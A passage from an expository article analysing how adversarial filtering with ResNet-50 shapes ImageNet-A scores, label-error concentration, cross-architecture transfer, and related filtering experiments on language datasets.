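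The rule assumes that a photograph has to fool one model once. To get into ImageNet-A, it had to fool two networks on ten crops each. The imaginary pool of 1,000 photographs shows how much this matters. If the filter keeps only photographs that defeat several independent attempts, the numbers change as follows:

| Failures required | Uncertain photographs left | Impossible photographs left | Score of a fresh copy |
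|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 30% |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 21% |
| 4 | 19 | 100 | 8% |
| 6 | 5 | 100 | 2% |

After 20 independent failures, almost no uncertain photographs would be left. But the 20 attempts for ImageNet-A were not independent. Ten crops of the same picture overlap a lot, so a network that mistakes a candle for a jack-o'-lantern in one crop will probably do so in the next. The filter was therefore stricter than a single attempt but less strict than 20 independent ones. The actual score matches the row for six failures, but that means little because the proportions in the pool are invented.

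The 15% ceiling works in the same direction because it removed many of ResNet-50's near misses. Retraining a network shifts its probabilities slightly, so a fresh copy would have had a good chance of getting those images right.

A strict filter's results depend less on the accidents of one training run. But all 20 attempts came from ResNet-50s, so repeating them couldn't remove photographs that are hard only for ResNet-50s. Suppose 40 of the 100 impossible photographs are easy for a model with a very different design or different training data. Those 40 will stay however many times a ResNet-50 filters the pool. A fresh ResNet-50 will then score close to zero on the filtered set, while the other model will score at least 40%.

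### Wrong labels survive more often than right ones

Some photographs are impossible only because their labels are wrong, and filtering concentrates these. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in the pool, $s$ the share of all photographs that survive the filter, and $s_w$ the share of wrongly labelled photographs that survive. The share of wrong labels afterwards is

$$P(\text{wrong label} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{e \, s_w}{s}$$

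Suppose 2% of the photographs in a pool have wrong labels and all of these survive filtering. If 11% of the whole pool survives, as it did for the dragonflies, wrong labels make up 18% of the remaining photographs, and a perfect classifier would score only about 82%.

The 2% rate of wrong labels is an assumption. For ImageNet itself, the makers' own check implies a rate of 0.3%, while Meding and colleagues cite an estimate of around 6% for the validation images. If 6% of the labels in a pool were wrong, more than half of those left after the same filter could be wrong.

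The filter removes some mislabeled photographs. If someone uploaded a damselfly as a dragonfly, the ResNet-50s may well have classified it as a dragonfly too, and the filter would have removed the photograph. The labeling errors that remain are mostly the more obvious ones, which a person can spot. That helps explain how the manual check could bring the error rate down to around 2%.

Improving the filter model makes the problem worse. A better model gets more of the correctly labelled photographs right, so $s$ shrinks while the mislabelled photographs stay, and a perfect model would leave only those.

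Phang and colleagues found something similar in language datasets where five people had labelled each example. The five agreed less often on the examples that survived filtering, and less still when a stronger model did the filtering. The researchers couldn't tell whether these examples were wrongly labelled, ambiguous or just difficult. Meding and colleagues used an automatic tool to find likely label errors in ImageNet's validation set, and these accounted for only a small part of the images that every model missed.

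ImageNet-O has a similar weakness. If the pool accidentally includes an image from a class ResNet-50 was trained on, the model will probably classify it correctly with high confidence, and the filter will count this as an error and keep the image.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

If models' errors become more alike as the models improve, filtering with a strong model will lower other strong models' scores more. Most of the recent evidence comes from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) divided 130 of them into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after an adjustment for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and a few models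 with an unusual architecture seemed to follow it too.

Goel and colleagues' measure differs from kappa because it also depends on which wrong answer each model gives. If one model calls a candle a torch and another calls it a jack-o'-lantern, kappa counts this as agreement. Goel and colleagues see this as a flaw, and it is one when judging how similar two models are. Kappa is still the better measure for predicting scores on a filtered set, because a filter only checks whether an answer is right. They report that the trend also appears with other measures.

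*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another, roughly twice the rate expected by chance or more. More accurate models agreed more often. This suggests that the models fail for similar reasons, but it doesn't show how often they fail on the same questions, which is what scores on a filtered test set depend on.

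*Ten Architectures, One Error* provides a small piece of evidence for images. The average overlap between two models' misclassified pixels was 0.471 across all ten models and 0.537 among the four best. Models with fewer errors should overlap less by chance, so the increase is probably real, although it comes from only four models and one kind of image. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper, goes further and assumes that progress removes a model's individual errors faster than those it shares with other models. It bases this assumption on published studies, including the two on language models.

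These studies don't imply that today's best image models share ResNet-50's errors, because they mostly compare strong models with one another. A score on ImageNet-A depends on how much a model's errors overlap with those of ResNet-50, an older network. New models' errors could become more similar to each other and less similar to ResNet-50's. A test set filtered by ResNet-50 would then get easier for all the new models, while a set filtered by one of them would be hard for the rest.

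### Tests built from old failures

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, warn of "adversarial benchmark contamination". A test built from the failures of earlier systems depends on those systems. Researchers then develop new systems with that test in mind, so the old failures still influence both what they build and how they judge it.

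Filtering on one model's errors can reverse the ranking of two other models. Suppose the filter model gets 75% of the pool right. One new model gets 80% right and has a kappa of 0.7 with the filter model, perhaps because it is an improved version of the same design. Another gets only 70% right but has a kappa of 0.3. By the formula for unequal accuracies, the better model scores 31% on the filtered set and the worse one 46%. A reader who saw only these scores would pick the less accurate model for classifying ordinary photographs from the pool.

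Mehrbakhsh and colleagues show that this kind of damage is sometimes reversible. They rate each image's difficulty by how often a large group of models gets it wrong. A model's overall accuracy is then a weighted average of its accuracy at each level of difficulty $h$:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_h p(h)\, R(h)$$

$p(h)$ is the share of images at level $h$, and $R(h)$ is the model's accuracy on them. If a harder test changes only the shares, one can estimate accuracy on the original test by measuring $R(h)$ on the hard test and weighting it by the original shares. They tried this with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures, using a version in which half the images were a random sample and half were among the hardest. A network trained on this version scored 69.05% on a test of the same kind. From its results at each level, they estimated that it would score 76.42% on the original images,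 and it scored 76.69%.

The method needs a fair sample of the original images at every level of difficulty. Its estimates were less accurate when the researchers also balanced the number of hard images per class. In one such case, they estimated a score of 78.75% for a network that actually scored 74.97%.

ImageNet-A doesn't meet either condition. Its filter removed the easy photographs, so the test can't measure how a model does on them. The filter also distorted the sample of photographs of middling difficulty. Two photographs that half of all models get wrong are equally difficult by this measure, but if ResNet-50 gets one right and the other wrong, only the second can be in ImageNet-A. Reweighting by difficulty can't correct for that, because the missing photographs are the ones that a model resembling ResNet-50 would have done well on.

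## Whether the failures carry over from ResNet-50 to other models

If the photographs in ImageNet-A were hard mainly for the ResNet-50 used to filter them, other models would do much better on them, and the models least like ResNet-50 would do best. We can check this roughly using published scores for a second ResNet-50 and for increasingly different networks. For comparison, random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on regular ImageNet photographs from these classes.

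### The same design with new weights

Researchers who test a ResNet-50 often download pretrained weights from torchvision, PyTorch's image library. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured 0.21% accuracy on ImageNet-A with torchvision's original weights, or 16 of 7,500 photographs. They got 0.17% when they repeated the test with other software versions, so tiny numerical differences can change a few answers. Li and colleagues measured 0.00% with a standard ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues probably used torchvision's original weights in their filter, since a separately trained network would be unlikely to score so close to zero.

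Hendrycks and colleagues measured 2.17% accuracy with a retrained ResNet-50, or about 163 correctly classified photographs. Chance effects in one training run therefore explain only about two percentage points of the drop from 90%. The other photographs could still be hard for every ResNet-50 but easy for other models.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to give a ResNet-50 different weaknesses. They first trained it on Places365, a collection of labelled scenes, because earlier research had found that networks trained on Places365 learn more object detectors and fewer texture detectors. After further training on ImageNet-1K, it scored 1.56%, lower than the network trained without Places365.

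In another experiment, they trained their new ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A (6,000 photographs) and tested it on the other 20%. It still scored below 2%, so the photographs probably don't share one simple feature that the network could learn to handle.

### Older convolutional networks

Several convolutional networks with other designs do about as badly as the new ResNet-50. They include AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012; VGG-16, which lacks ResNet-50's connections that add a block's input to its output; DenseNet-121, which passes each layer's output to all later layers in its block; and MobileNetV3-Small, a light network for phones. The ImageNet accuracies below come from Taesiri and colleagues.

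| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A, measured by Hendrycks and colleagues | ImageNet-A, measured by Taesiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16% | 1.77% | 1.75% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 67.42% | – | 2.73% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.45% | 1.15% | 1.37% |
| VGG-16 | 71.37% | 2.63% | 2.69% |
| ResNet-34 | – | 1.87% | – |
| DenseNet-121 | – | 2.16% | – |
| ResNet-50, retrained | – | 2.17% | – |

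DenseNet-121 was not used in the filtering, yet it scores almost the same as the retrained ResNet-50. VGG-16 scores half a point higher. This is good evidence that the failures carry over to other convolutional networks of that period.

AlexNet is the odd one out. It is 13 points less accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet, but it scores higher on ImageNet-A. To see whether chance could explain this, one can compute the standard error of a score $p$ measured on $n$ photographs:

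$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 2% on 7,500 photographs has a standard error of 0.16 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.3 points either way. Hendrycks and colleagues measured AlexNet 0.62 points ahead of ResNet-18, a lead of about 47 photographs and more than three times the standard error of the difference. Taesiri and colleagues measured a lead of 0.38 points, slightly under two standard errors, so the two networks might be equally accurate.

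Even a tie between ResNet-18 and AlexNet on ImageNet-A would be strange, because ResNet-18 did better on the other test sets Taesiri and colleagues tried. It beat AlexNet by 13 points on ObjectNet, 11 on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects) and 9 on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings). MobileNetV3-Small is also slightly less accurate than ResNet-18 on ImageNet but scores twice as high on ImageNet-A, although newer training methods may account for some of that difference.

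These comparisons suggest a real but small penalty for ResNets, of perhaps one or two percentage points. The measured penalty could hardly be larger, because these networks all score under 3%. If the filter halved the number of images a network classified correctly, its score might only fall from 2% to 1%. The penalty could therefore be proportionally large and still explain almost none of the gap between 2% and 90%.

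### Deeper and redesigned ResNets

Deeper ResNets, which stack more of the same kind of block as ResNet-50, do better than any of the older networks in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 4.72% accuracy for ResNet-101 and 6.05% for ResNet-152, so adding depth to a ResNet can partly overcome whatever the filter selected against.

Changes to the blocks help too. Squeeze-and-excitation modules, which strengthen or weaken a network's features depending on the whole image, raise ResNet-50's score to 6.17%. Res2Net-50 keeps ResNet-50's overall layout but lets each block process patterns at several sizes, and it scores 14.59%. Its 152-layer version scores 22.4%. These gains make Hendrycks and colleagues optimistic about better architectures, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because comparing published designs doesn't separate the effect of a design from the effect of its training.

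A fairer check for a penalty specific to the ResNet family would compare a ResNet with an unrelated convolutional network of the same ImageNet accuracy. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) lists a ResNet-101 with 78.0% on ImageNet and 6.3% on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-B0, which was designed by automated search, scored 77.69% and 7.01% in tests by Taesiri and colleagues. The 0.7-point gap on ImageNet-A is small enough to be chance.

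The two published scores for ResNet-101, 4.72% and 6.3%, differ by more than four standard errors, so sampling error is not the main source of uncertainty in these comparisons. Differences in training runs and image preparation can change a score by more than the apparent penalty inferred from AlexNet and ResNet-18.

### A transformer and CLIP with the same ImageNet accuracy

Vision transformers score much higher than the older convolutional networks. Hendrycks and colleagues tested DeiT, a family of vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The tiny version scored 7.25%, the small one 19.1% and the base one 28.2%. DeiT-small has about 22 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million, so size doesn't explain DeiT-small's higher score.

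Better models usually score higher on every test, so it is hard to tell whether a transformer does well because it differs from the filter model or because it is a better model overall. Taesiri and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a transformer, ViT-B/32, that have the same ImageNet accuracy. They also tested a version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, whose ImageNet accuracy is slightly lower.

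| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.75% | 75.75% | 75.03% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.21% | 9.64% | 71.28% |
| ObjectNet | 36.18% | 30.89% | 66.32% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.39% | 41.29% | 87.74% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.91% | 26.83% | 58.23% |

ViT-B/32 leads ResNet-50 by 9.4 points on ImageNet-A but trails it by 5.3 points on ObjectNet, where no model's errors influenced the choice of photographs. Taken alone, the two test sets would support opposite conclusions about which model copes better with unfamiliar photographs.

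The ResNet-50 in this table has the weights that were probably part of the filter, so its 0.21% is the wrong baseline. Against the retrained network's 2.17%, the transformer's lead on ImageNet-A shrinks to about 7.5 points, but it still gets more than four times as many photographs right. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it gets only about 17% more right than ResNet-50, and on ObjectNet about 15% fewer.

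The filter probably explains some of this difference, since a transformer is likely to have lower error consistency with ResNet-50 than another ResNet-50 does. But ViT-B/32 also leads on two other tests, so it may have a real advantage on some kinds of unusual pictures. ImageNet-A could contain more of the pictures ViT-B/32 handles well.

CLIP's score is harder to attribute to the filter, because CLIP also beats ResNet-50 by 30 points on ObjectNet and by 35 on ImageNet-Sketch. Given those leads, one would expect a large lead on ImageNet-A too. Overlap between CLIP's training images and ImageNet-A could also add to the lead.

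Still, CLIP has about the same ImageNet accuracy as ResNet-50 and classifies 71.28% of the images correctly, so blurry pictures, unrecognisable objects and wrong labels can't explain most of ResNet-50's failures. At most, the 29% or so that CLIP misses would be impossible for any model to classify, but some of those misses must be due to CLIP's own weaknesses.

The CLIP comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture because CLIP ViT-L/14 also differs from ResNet-50 in size, training data and how it learns classes. Testing the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder would keep the filter model's general architecture while changing the training data. Experiments on ordinary ResNet-50s already show that architecture is only part of the explanation.

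### How much training changes a ResNet-50's score

The ViT-B/32 weights in the matched comparison come from torchvision. According to PyTorch's *vit_b_32* documentation page, its developers trained the model from scratch with a modified version of DeiT's recipe. The model was therefore trained without extra images, but its training procedure was more elaborate than the original ResNet-50's. It included stronger data augmentation, which means altering the training images to make them more varied.

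The same kind of change has a large effect on ResNet-50. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match. CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and MoEx swaps statistics of the network's internal features between images. AugMix combines several distorted copies of an image, and DeepAugment distorts images by running them through another network.

| How the ResNet-50 was trained | ImageNet-A | Measured by |
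|---|---|---|
| Original torchvision weights | 0.21% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| Ordinary training, from scratch | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| AugMix | 3.8% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 3.94% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| Mixup | 6.6% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| CutMix | 7.3% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| MoEx and CutMix | 8.60% | Taesiri and colleagues |
| ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet-1K | 11.41% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
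| Torchvision's newer recipe | 16.62% | Taesiri and colleagues |

The last row matters most for the question of architecture. PyTorch's *How to Train State of the Art Models Using TorchVision Latest Primitives* describes the newer recipe, which trains a plain ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet with no outside data. The resulting network classifies more than seven times as many photographs correctly as the retrained network, and it beats ViT-B/32 by seven points. The comparison with ViT-B/32 is no longer matched, since the new recipe also improves ordinary ImageNet accuracy, but the design of a ResNet-50 evidently doesn't keep its accuracy near zero.

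Hendrycks and colleagues were less impressed by augmentation. Mixup and CutMix raised their baseline by only 4.4 and 5.1 points, which they called lacklustre. Training on images with the textures of paintings, which helps a great deal with computer-generated corruptions, added 0.13 points. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny alterations to its input, lowered the score to 1.68%. The gains from Mixup and CutMix are small against a 90% ceiling but large compared with the differences between the older architectures. Torchvision's newer recipe also shows that combining improvements can help much more than any single method Hendrycks and colleagues tried.

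Different training recipes also help on different tests, even when the architecture is the same. In a second experiment by Taesiri and colleagues, the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 10.6 points higher than a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and 8.5 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-A, it beats the retrained network by less than two points. The network trained with MoEx and CutMix beats the retrained network by about six points on ImageNet-A. But it scored slightly below the standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.7 points above it on ObjectNet.

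Two explanations fit these results, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish them. CutMix trains a network to recognise an object beside part of another one, which may help with the cluttered scenes in ImageNet-A. Alternatively, a network trained differently from the filter model may make different mistakes, so it gets some of these images right without being more robust in general.

Extra training images also help, but not in proportion to their number. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images in roughly 21,000 classes, more than ten times as many images as ImageNet-1K. Pretraining on it added 9.2 points, less than torchvision's newer recipe adds with no extra images.

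### Attempts at a fair comparison with transformers

Since training matters so much, several groups have tried to compare transformers with convolutional networks trained in the same way. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-small for 100 passes through ImageNet each. The two networks reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.9% and 76.8%, but DeiT-small scored 9.0 points higher on ImageNet-A.

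The transformer in this comparison was trained with Mixup, CutMix and another augmentation method, and the ResNet-50 with none of them. Bai and colleagues therefore aligned the training recipes. DeiT-small still beat a ResNet-101 trained with an aligned recipe by 3.37 points, although the ResNet-101 has about twice as many parameters. Bai and colleagues credit most of the transformer's advantage to its attention-based architecture.

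Selecting ImageNet-A's images with a ResNet-50 biases this comparison against ResNets, and that bias alone might explain a lead of 3.37 points. But Bai and colleagues also found that DeiT-small beat ResNet-50 by 9.9 points on ImageNet-C, which contains images with computer-generated corruptions, and by 4.7 points on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs. Neither test used a model to filter its images, so at least part of the transformer's advantage in their first comparison did not come from the filter.

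In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) came to the opposite conclusion, that convolutional networks cope better with natural shifts when training is equal. They trained 49 designs with the same basic augmentation and the same number of passes through the training data. Their five best networks on ImageNet-A were two versions of Swin, a transformer that looks at the image through small windows, and three convolutional networks, including a ResNet-152. The plain transformer ViT-B/16 scored only 3.87%, compared with 2.1% for ResNet-50.

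Equal training isn't necessarily fair, however, because plain transformers need more augmentation than convolutional networks do. Under this recipe ViT-B/16 reached 66.7% on ImageNet, about ten points less than ResNet-50, but it still beat ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. So did Mixer-B/16, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, which scored 62.6% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-A. AlexNet's lead over ResNet-18 follows the same pattern, which we would expect if the filter lowered ResNets' scores by a point or two.

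The training recipe can also make a large difference to a transformer's score, as the results for ViT-B/16 show. *Training data efficient image transformers distillation through attention* (2021), which introduced DeiT, describes its base model as identical to ViT-B apart from the training. The same design scored 3.87% with the plain recipe and 28.2% as DeiT-base. Tang and colleagues got only 6.47% when they tried DeiT's training settings themselves, so reproducing a recipe's benefits can depend on easily missed details.

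Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped the transformer more than the ResNet in these experiments. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.8% to 23.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 2.1% to 8.1% for ResNet-50. The transformer also gained more on ImageNet-C, whose images were not selected with a ResNet. Its robustness score rose from 29.9 to 50.2, while the ResNet's rose from 41.4 to 42.7. This suggests that transformers make better use of the extra images, and that the ResNet's smaller gain on ImageNet-A is not just an effect of the filter.

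Input size also affects the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), the transformer DeiT-small scored 19.9% on images 224 pixels wide, while ResNets redesigned for robustness scored between 11.8% and 14.0%. At 320 pixels, DeiT-small scored 23.6% and the redesigned ResNets between 19.0% and 22.3%. Most of the apparent advantage of the transformer's design disappeared at the larger size, where its lead over the best redesigned ResNet fell from 5.9 points to 1.3. An ordinary ResNet-50 improved from 7.0% to 15.5%. The paper suggests that objects tend to be smaller in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet, so larger images give convolutional networks more of the detail they need.

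### Does failing everywhere make the test fair?

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, argue that ImageNet-A makes comparisons between ResNets and other architectures unfair because its images were selected because a ResNet misclassified them. They compared large models all pretrained on ImageNet-21K, including BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets. The gap on ImageNet-A between BiT and the transformer ViT-L/16 was almost 11 points, but it fell below 7 when they changed how they prepared the test images. A gap on this test can therefore reflect the filter's bias and the image preparation as well as real differences between the models.

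Hendrycks and colleagues had already defended their choice of filter by arguing that the images fool every model family they tested. They point out that this wasn't guaranteed, since most adversarial perturbations made for one model carry over only to models of the same family, and examples that fool BERT don't reliably fool GPT-1, a weaker language model. Yet ImageNet-A caused large drops in accuracy even for transformers with no convolutions. DeiT-base, the best model they list, gets about 72% of the photographs wrong.

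The transformers probably do badly on ImageNet-A because they share ResNet-50's errors, and not because photographs from Flickr and iNaturalist are hard in general. ResNet-50 probably recognised most of the dragonflies in the unfiltered candidate pool, and a good transformer presumably would too, so the pool doesn't seem hard enough to explain the transformer's much lower accuracy on ImageNet-A. Testing the transformers on the whole pool would settle this, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't report such scores.

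Pinto and colleagues raise a different question, because a test can be hard for every model family and still be harder for one of them. If the filter lowers ResNets' accuracy by an extra ten points, both families will do badly and the ranking will still be wrong. There is strong evidence that the families share weaknesses, but a lead of a few points over an ordinary ResNet-50 is little help in judging which design is more robust.

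The concern is less serious for convolutional networks that differ more from the filter model. ConvNeXt-Base uses only convolutions but borrows many design choices and training methods from transformers. Taesiri and colleagues measured its accuracy at 83.49% on ImageNet and 33.99% on ImageNet-A, compared with 83.37% and 34.87% for the transformer Swin-B. The ImageNet-A difference is about 66 photographs, slightly more than one standard error. Li and colleagues report 38.09% on ImageNet-A for EfficientNet-B7, another convolutional network trained without extra images, though its input images are much larger. If the filter penalised convolution itself, these networks should score well below transformers of similar ImageNet accuracy. The penalty seems to fall mainly on networks that resemble ResNet-50 in both design and training.

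## What happens when a different model does the filtering

Hendrycks and colleagues filtered ImageNet-A with only one model, ResNet-50, so its scores can't show what would have changed with a different filter, such as a vision transformer. The direct test is to filter the same pool with different models and compare the results. The most thorough experiment of this kind used language models. For images, researchers have built several test sets around the failures of other models, though mostly from different pools.

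### Eighteen filters on the same language data

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models to filter four datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The weakest model, a small network trained on very little text, scored 60.2% on MNLI, and the strongest, DeBERTa-v3-large, scored 90.8%.

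They used AFLite, the algorithm that filtered WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues had applied it to a whole dataset before splitting the data into training and test parts. Phang and colleagues wanted to change only the test, so they adapted it:

1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the training data (10% for MNLI and SNLI, 5,000 questions for the others), and use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
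2. Train 64 simple linear classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random subset of the training examples.
3. Have each classifier label the training examples left out of its subset, and every remaining test example.
4. Delete the training examples that the classifiers label correctly most often, up to a fixed number per round, provided the classifiers get them right at least 75% of the time.
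5. Delete every test example that at least 75% of the classifiers (48 of the 64) label correctly, with no limit on the number.
6. Repeat until too few training examples qualify for deletion.

The linear classifiers are never trained on the test examples. The 18 models being tested are trained on the unfiltered training data, so any fall in their scores comes from the choice of test examples. In most cases, the first round alone removed more than half of the test set.

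### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models. Most of the 18 scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after DeBERTa-v3-large filtered it. Random guessing would score about 33%. The effect was smaller on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters.

The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets when the filter was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, so a weak filter keeps the examples that break those rules. A strong filter gets many of these examples right and removes them. AlexNet's small lead over ResNet-18 on ImageNet-A could have a similar cause, since AlexNet is a much weaker network than ResNet-50 and may fail on different photographs.

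The models' ranking also changed with the filter, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues point out that noise explains part of this. A strong filter leaves mostly examples on which every model is close to guessing, and scores on these two datasets fell between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart. If 2,000 examples survived the filter, a score of 40% would have a standard error of 1.1 points, so neighbouring models would often swap places by luck. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further from chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

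But noise can't explain why the filter models themselves dropped in rank. On a test set filtered with its own pretrained version, a model usually fell several places, and its rank never improved. Noise should have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down. The penalty may still be small in points, since neighbours are 0.6 points apart and a model only has to lose three points to fall five places.

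Le Bras and colleagues had run a smaller version of this experiment on SNLI, with three filters of increasing strength. The weakest was ESIM, a network that predates BERT. The scores below are percentages.

| Model tested | No filter | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (with different word representations) | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
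| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

The three models always rank in the same order, but the gaps between them depend on the filter. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points without a filter, by 9.6 when BERT does the filtering and by 5.6 when RoBERTa does. BERT's lead over ESIM is largest, at 13.2 points, on the set that ESIM filtered. Each of these filters seems to have lowered its own model's score by several points more than the other models' scores. This evidence is less clean than that of Phang and colleagues because the models here were also trained on filtered data, so the filter changed both the training data and the test.

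The people in the table also did worse on filtered examples, which is consistent with Phang and colleagues' finding that labellers agreed less on them. On average, 88.5% of votes matched the official label on the full MNLI test, compared with 73.2% on the examples left after filtering with DeBERTa-v3-large. The lowest possible figure is 60%, since an example needed at least three matching votes out of five to enter the dataset. Models that differ by a point or two on such a test may differ mainly in how they handle examples that people dispute.

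Phang and colleagues also looked at tests that people wrote to fool a model while seeing its answers. In the second and third rounds of one such test, ANLI, the writers' target was the large version of RoBERTa. Most other models scored about at chance on these rounds, and the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa scored well below chance, which would be very unlikely if the questions had not been selected against it.

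### When a stronger model arrives

Phang and colleagues could include strong models among their filters because those models already existed. In practice, people filter with the models available at the time, and better ones come later. The best-known case is SWAG, where BERT nearly matched people within months of the dataset's release. The classifiers used to screen SWAG's wrong endings were much weaker than BERT, and their screening evidently didn't make the endings hard for BERT. A weak filter doesn't always fail this badly. In the SNLI experiment, filtering with ESIM still lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points.

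Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, filtered a legal test set of 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Wrong options often contain something found in no statute, so a model may be able to recognise the right one without seeing the question. To try to remove questions that can be answered this way, Ovcharov gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times in random order, and dropped every question it got right five or more times, which left 8,128.

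Haiku 4.5 answered 20.4% of the remaining questions correctly without seeing them, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, answered 51.5% correctly. Its combined results on kept and rejected questions suggest it would have scored about 60% on the whole bank. So the filter removed nearly all of what Haiku 4.5 could exploit but lowered GPT-5.6's score by only about nine points.

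Some models prefer certain positions, and one small model answered A to 92% of the questions, so Ovcharov subtracted the score that each model's habits alone would earn. Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four kept a sizeable advantage:

| Model | Score with the question hidden | Points above habit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 10.5 |
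| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 8.1 |

The other 14 were at most 3.1 points above habit. Ovcharov added Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in November 2026, and the results showed that the problem wasn't limited to one pair of developers. A model's strength seems to have mattered more than which company made it, because Sonnet 4.6 comes from the same company as the filter and still beat most models from other companies.

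The questions have been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorised them. To check this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sometimes could, but they did no better on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.6 was not tested this way, so memorisation could still explain part of its score.

Ovcharov was filtering to remove a shortcut, whereas the SWAG team mainly wanted a hard test. The result is relevant to the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that ImageNet-A has "limited spurious cues". A ResNet-50 filter may leave many cues that a stronger model can use, in which case part of that model's high score could come from shortcuts.

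### Why images may behave differently

These results may not apply directly to photographs, partly because MNLI and ImageNet-A have different chance levels. An MNLI question has three possible answers, so a strong filter quickly pushes scores down to the level of guessing. ImageNet-A has 200 classes and a chance level of 0.5%, which leaves room for modern classifiers' scores to differ. But the older convolutional networks all score under 3%, so their ranking is about as fragile as the rankings on filtered MNLI.

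The language models were also more alike in design than the image models. Most of the 18 that Phang and colleagues tested were transformers of one general type, and none differed from the others as much as CLIP differs from a ResNet. But a language model tested on data filtered with its own pretrained version shared its starting weights with the filter, whereas a ResNet-50 trained from scratch does not share them with the model that filtered ImageNet-A.

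The shortcuts also have different sources. People who write wrong answers for a text dataset leave traces in their wording, and photographs contain no such answers. Image labels usually record a fact, such as whether a picture shows a candle, while whether one sentence implies another can be a matter of judgement. Graduate students also checked ImageNet-A by hand, and the experiments of Phang and colleagues had no comparable check.

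Le Bras and colleagues tested whether models generalize better when trained only on examples selected by AFLite. On these tests, the selected examples worked better than the full dataset for a language model, but not for an image model. RoBERTa did better on HANS, a test designed to defeat shortcuts, when trained on a third of SNLI chosen by AFLite than when trained on all of it. On one part of HANS, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 46.3%. EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network, scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A when trained on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on all the images.

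### Filtering ImageNet with an EfficientNet

That experiment also produced a filtered version of ImageNet's validation images. Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7 on a fifth of ImageNet and used its features to run AFLite on the rest, stopping when 40% remained. This filter is much milder than ImageNet-A's, which kept under 2% of the dragonfly images. The table gives each network's accuracy after training on all of ImageNet, on a random 40% and on the filtered 40%. Networks trained on the filtered 40% are also tested on filtered images.

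| Network | All of ImageNet | Random 40% | Filtered 40% | Random minus filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3% | 69.6% | 50.2% | 19.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% | 15.3 |
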